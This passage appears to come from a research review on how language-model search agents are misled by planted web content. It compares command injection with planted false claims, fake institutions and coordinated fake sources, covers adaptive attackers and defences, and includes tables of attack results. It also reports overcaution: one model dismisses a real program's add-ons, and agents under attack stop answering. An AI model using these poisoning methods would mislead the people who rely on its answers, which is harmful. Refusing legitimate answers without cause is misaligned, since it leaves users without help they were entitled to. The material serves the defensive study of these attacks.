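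Some researchers want models to defer to their documents. *FIDES* (2026), which is unrelated to Microsoft's system of the same name, tests models with passages altered to contradict what they learned in training. In one example, the answer from training is Winston Churchill, the altered passage says Anthony Eden, and Eden counts as the faithful answer. This is a sensible test of whether a model uses its documents, but a model that scores well would also be easy to mislead. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, describes the same tradeoff, in which an agent with less access to outside knowledge is harder to poison but less useful on fast-moving subjects.

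People who build injection defences also recognise that blocking commands doesn't keep false text out of answers. *MINE* (2026), which proposes such a defence, distinguishes poisoning, which changes the answer to a question, from injection, which changes the task. CaMeL doesn't claim to stop attacks that only change text. Neither PoisonedRAG's planted texts nor Germain's hot-dog article contained a command.

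The argument is correct about separation, but it doesn't follow that planted claims will usually work. A capable model might weigh evidence as a careful reader does. For example, it could detect that no other page mentions the laboratory tests of Filter C, or that the publisher is unknown.

### Commands and claims in the same test

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of attack. The researchers asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the ten search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. An attack succeeded if the model recommended that product or service.

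| Planted material | Results replaced | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden false evidence | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |
| False search extract | 1 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Page from a fake institution | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% | 2.3% | 0% |
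| Fake institution, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 3 | 37.2% | 65.9% | 2.3% | 0% |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare directly because the visible page and the hiding places were identical. Gemini 3 Flash almost never obeyed hidden commands, but it was eight times as likely to go along with hidden false statements of fact. On average, the models rarely obeyed hidden commands, at least in these fixed attacks, but were still easy to sway with fake evidence.

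The last two columns support the careful-reader reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched little and seems to have relied more on what it had learned in training.

Some of this resistance may come from a general tendency to reject unfamiliar things. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program. With no attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight cases out of ten, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time. When three planted sources recommended an add-on that didn't exist, Claude rejected it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten and gave the command to install it. The two models are close to the extremes in the arithmetic above, where p is 0 or 1.

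The main test promoted brands the models had little reason to know, which gives a model grounds for suspicion. A model has less reason to suspect a false claim about an existing filter. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so a result of zero here raises the same doubts as a zero on a fixed set of commands.

### A model told to believe its documents

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how a system's answers change as more of the retrieved text becomes false. The system gave three passages to a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to run on a small computer, and told it to answer only from them or say that it lacked the information. A program altered some of the passages by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation. The altered text contained no commands. The experiment produced 1,911 answers to 37 different questions.

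| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers repeating a false detail | Answers declining to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column of results counts only questions that the model answered correctly from clean passages. Its last figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 52% to 92%. The other two columns cover all answers. They overlap because more than half of the answers that repeated a false detail also said the information was insufficient.

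Fasolino calls the lost answers "fooled", but the model often declined to answer instead of repeating the lie. Whether that difference matters depends on what the attacker wants. A seller promoting Filter C needs the model to repeat the claim, but a competitor who only wants to keep Filter A out of the answer also succeeds when the model declines. The model was more likely to repeat swapped names and numbers (15.2% of answers) than inserted negations (1.1%).

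In one control, the model received no passages and was allowed to answer from memory. It answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.6% from clean passages. In another, it received three true but irrelevant passages and declined to answer in all 147 cases, although it evidently knew most of the answers. It was following the developer's instruction to use only the passages, so it would pass a test of the instruction hierarchy. But that instruction also kept it from using knowledge that could have exposed the false passages.

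These rates don't carry over to current assistants. The model is small, the questions concern famous facts, and some of the edits contradicted themselves, such as one that put the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". A language model could write more consistent falsehoods, which might succeed more often. The result does show that telling a model to stick to its sources, a common way to prevent invented answers, can leave it with no defence when those sources are false.

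### Do better models judge sources better?

An early attempt to find out what persuades a model came from Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*. They collected real web paragraphs on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then gave a model two paragraphs with opposite answers and recorded which one it sided with. A paragraph's win rate is

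win rate = (answers that agree with the paragraph) / (all its comparisons with opposing paragraphs).

If a "yes" paragraph is paired with each of eight "no" paragraphs, in both orders, and the model answers "yes" in 12 of the 16 trials, the "yes" paragraph's win rate is 75%.

Across five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, relevance to the question mattered more than signs of quality. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or made a paragraph slightly less convincing. Adding a sentence that merely said the text was about the question made it considerably more convincing. When Wan and colleagues asked models directly how convincing a paragraph was, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs swayed their answers.

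That result counted against the careful-reader view, but the test left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models couldn't consider who had published a paragraph or when. Newer models do use such information. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting facts with named sources and found that they consistently preferred governments, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Many people would choose the same order. But an attacker can exploit it by impersonating a preferred source, which may be why the fake institutions in Chen and colleagues' test worked as often as they did.

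Models are also uneven at checking a page against what they already know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes them as relying on memory for well-known facts and deferring to documents when they are unsure. The quality of the false text also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies that seemed to disagree. In one, models kept to their memory 47% of the time when researchers simply swapped names in a passage. In the other, models followed fluent, coherent false passages 96% of the time.

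A model can also go wrong by relying on its memory. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which large models rejected correct documents because the documents contradicted their memory. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), documents are least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Such a model could reject the news that Filter A has lost its certification and still accept the false article about Filter C, a product missing from its memory.

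Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, kept models from answering from memory by generating four fictional webs with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events. They let models search these webs freely and, in half of the runs, put one plausible false article at the top of the first search results. Several other articles still gave the true answer.

| | Correct, no false article | Correct, one false article | Share of correct answers lost |
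|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

GPT-5, o3 and o1 reason before they answer, and GPT-4o doesn't. Reasoning seems to have helped a little, but none of the models read their sources the way a careful person would. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 searches and page visits without the false article and 6.61 with it, so it hardly looked further when its sources conflicted. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it, which shows that the evidence was good enough to answer correctly. But that comparison used a small sample from one of the four webs, and the participants knew that its contents were invented.

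Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models rely too heavily on the top result, though they didn't test other positions. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash was about as easy to mislead wherever the planted pages appeared. The attack succeeded more often as the number of apparently independent sources grew, from 39% of the time with one planted source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference.

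The newest of these models, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so all of them are over a year old. More recent evidence suggests that models can learn to read more critically. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) had a language model rate how believable 240 false claims and 40 true ones were. The model rated the true claims 0.77 points higher on average, and a briefing on how misinformation works increased the gap to 2.06 points. The briefing raised the ratings of true claims and lowered those of false ones, so it didn't just make the model more suspicious. It also helped with false claims on which the model reported no reliable knowledge. But GPT-4o wrote all of the false claims, and nobody rewrote them to get past the briefing.

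In Chen and colleagues' search test, a warning to examine and compare sources helped less. It lowered the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

### When protection removes legitimate text

Blocking commands can also make an answer less accurate. A retrieved manual for Filter A may include commands such as "Flush the filter for five minutes before first use" or "Never use with hot water". A household needs to know these, but an assistant that had learned to skip anything resembling a command might leave them out.

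Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a test for this. In one example, the task is to list every university in a document, and the researchers insert a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the inserted text answers "California". One that treats it as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Ordinary injection tests count the last two results as equally good. The study separates them with two measures:

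- security = 1 − the share of outputs that obey the inserted text;
- fidelity = 1 − the share of outputs that leave it out.

The test has 1,168 examples of translating, editing, extracting names and counting them. The researchers ran it on 48 configurations of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, with different amounts of reasoning and, for some open models, an added defence. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show the effects of four defences. Earlier sections described three of them, SecAlign, ASIDE and the role vectors of Wu and colleagues. The fourth, DefensiveTokens, adds a few specially trained tokens to the model's input.

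| Defence | Obeyed the inserted text | Left it out | Treated it as part of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Role vectors | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

(The rows don't add up to 100%, because a model can obey the text and process it too, or produce something else entirely.)

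Every defence made the model leave out more text. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost equally secure, but DefensiveTokens omitted the inserted text twice as often. Among commercial models without an added defence, Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity, while Gemini 3 Flash had 63.4% and 90.4%. In a separate test of 252 tool-using tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never obeyed the inserted text, but they left it out in 27% to 47% of cases.

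The fidelity measure makes the loss look somewhat worse than it is. SecAlign lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on that measure from 92.3% to 73.9%. But it also raised the share of outputs that handled the inserted text properly from 50.2% to 67.0%, because the model now correctly handled many examples in which it had previously obeyed the text. The inserted text was also artificial and often included phrases typical of attacks. A search assistant can often drop such a sentence without harm, although a translator has to keep it. We can't tell from the study how often a protected assistant would omit a genuine warning from a manual.

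Hermon and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on the cost of each mistake. If C₁ is the cost of obeying an attacker and C₂ the cost of dropping legitimate text, a system should drop a suspicious sentence when the probability that it is an attack exceeds

C₂ / (C₁ + C₂).

If obeying an attacker is nine times as costly, the threshold is 10%. For a translation service with the costs reversed, it is 90%.

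Better training can improve both measures. The researchers trained the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B further, rewarding it most for processing the inserted text, less for ignoring it and least for obeying it. On editing tasks, which the extra training didn't include, the share of outputs that omitted the text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model still obeyed it less than 1% of the time. So the loss of legitimate text seems to be a fault of current training methods that developers can reduce. But the inserted texts were fixed, and an attacker who adapts them might get around the new training.

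A defence against commands may make planted claims more effective. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested spotlighting, which marks retrieved text as data, on the open model GLM-5. When planted content misstated what the agent had observed, GLM-5 followed it in 7.1% of cases without spotlighting and 18.6% with it. This may be because labelling text as information makes the model more likely to accept it as true, but that is a guess from one result. The study also found that GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were better at flagging content aimed at their goal than content that misstated facts.

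### Tests with adaptive planted claims

To settle the question, researchers would have to test the most capable current models against attackers who plant claims without commands and revise them after each failure. The test should count how often the model's answer moves towards the attacker's. It should also include accurate pages that correct errors in the model's memory, since a model that ignored every document would otherwise get a perfect score.

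*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its attacker is a language model that adds forged documents to an agent's search results, studies which ones worked and improves its methods over three rounds. The defending agent receives a description of the attacker's current methods, which is more help than a real defender usually has. The table shows the results after the third round, averaged over three sets of 100 questions.

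| Model | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Accepted forged evidence | Stopped answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 84% | 28% | 42% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 17% | 19% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 9% | 14% | 75% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80% | 30% | 7% | 46% |
| GLM-5.1 | 83% | 60% | 4% | 30% |

Adaptation made a large difference. Under the same kind of defence, two older attacks that don't adapt misled the agents or kept them from answering in 18% and 38% of cases, compared with 65% for the adaptive attacker in the last round. The results partly support the careful-reader reply, because GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5 rarely accepted the forged evidence. But they often noticed a contradiction they couldn't resolve, so the user got no answer. A careful reader would have worked out which source to believe at least some of the time.

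The test counts an attack as successful if the agent relies on forged evidence or gives up. It doesn't measure whether an attacker can steer the agent to a particular answer, so we can't tell how many households would end up with Filter C. Wang and colleagues also used only models from Chinese developers and questions with short factual answers.

No published test seems to have done the same for the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kurakin and colleagues used attacks that adapted to Gemini 4 Argon, but these planted commands rather than claims. Chen and colleagues planted claims and tested models from all three companies, but they didn't adapt their pages to the models, which are no longer the newest. Counting only successful attacks may also not be enough. In 15% of Chen and colleagues' failed citation-chain attacks, the model didn't recommend the attacker's product, but its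 answer still moved noticeably toward doing so.

A good test would also let the attacker control several pages. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes research in which cross-checking by agents often weakened the effect of a single planted page, but coordinated entries in every search's results were much more successful. If flagship models withstood such an attacker and still accepted honest corrections, planted claims would be a much smaller practical problem than the deference argument suggests.
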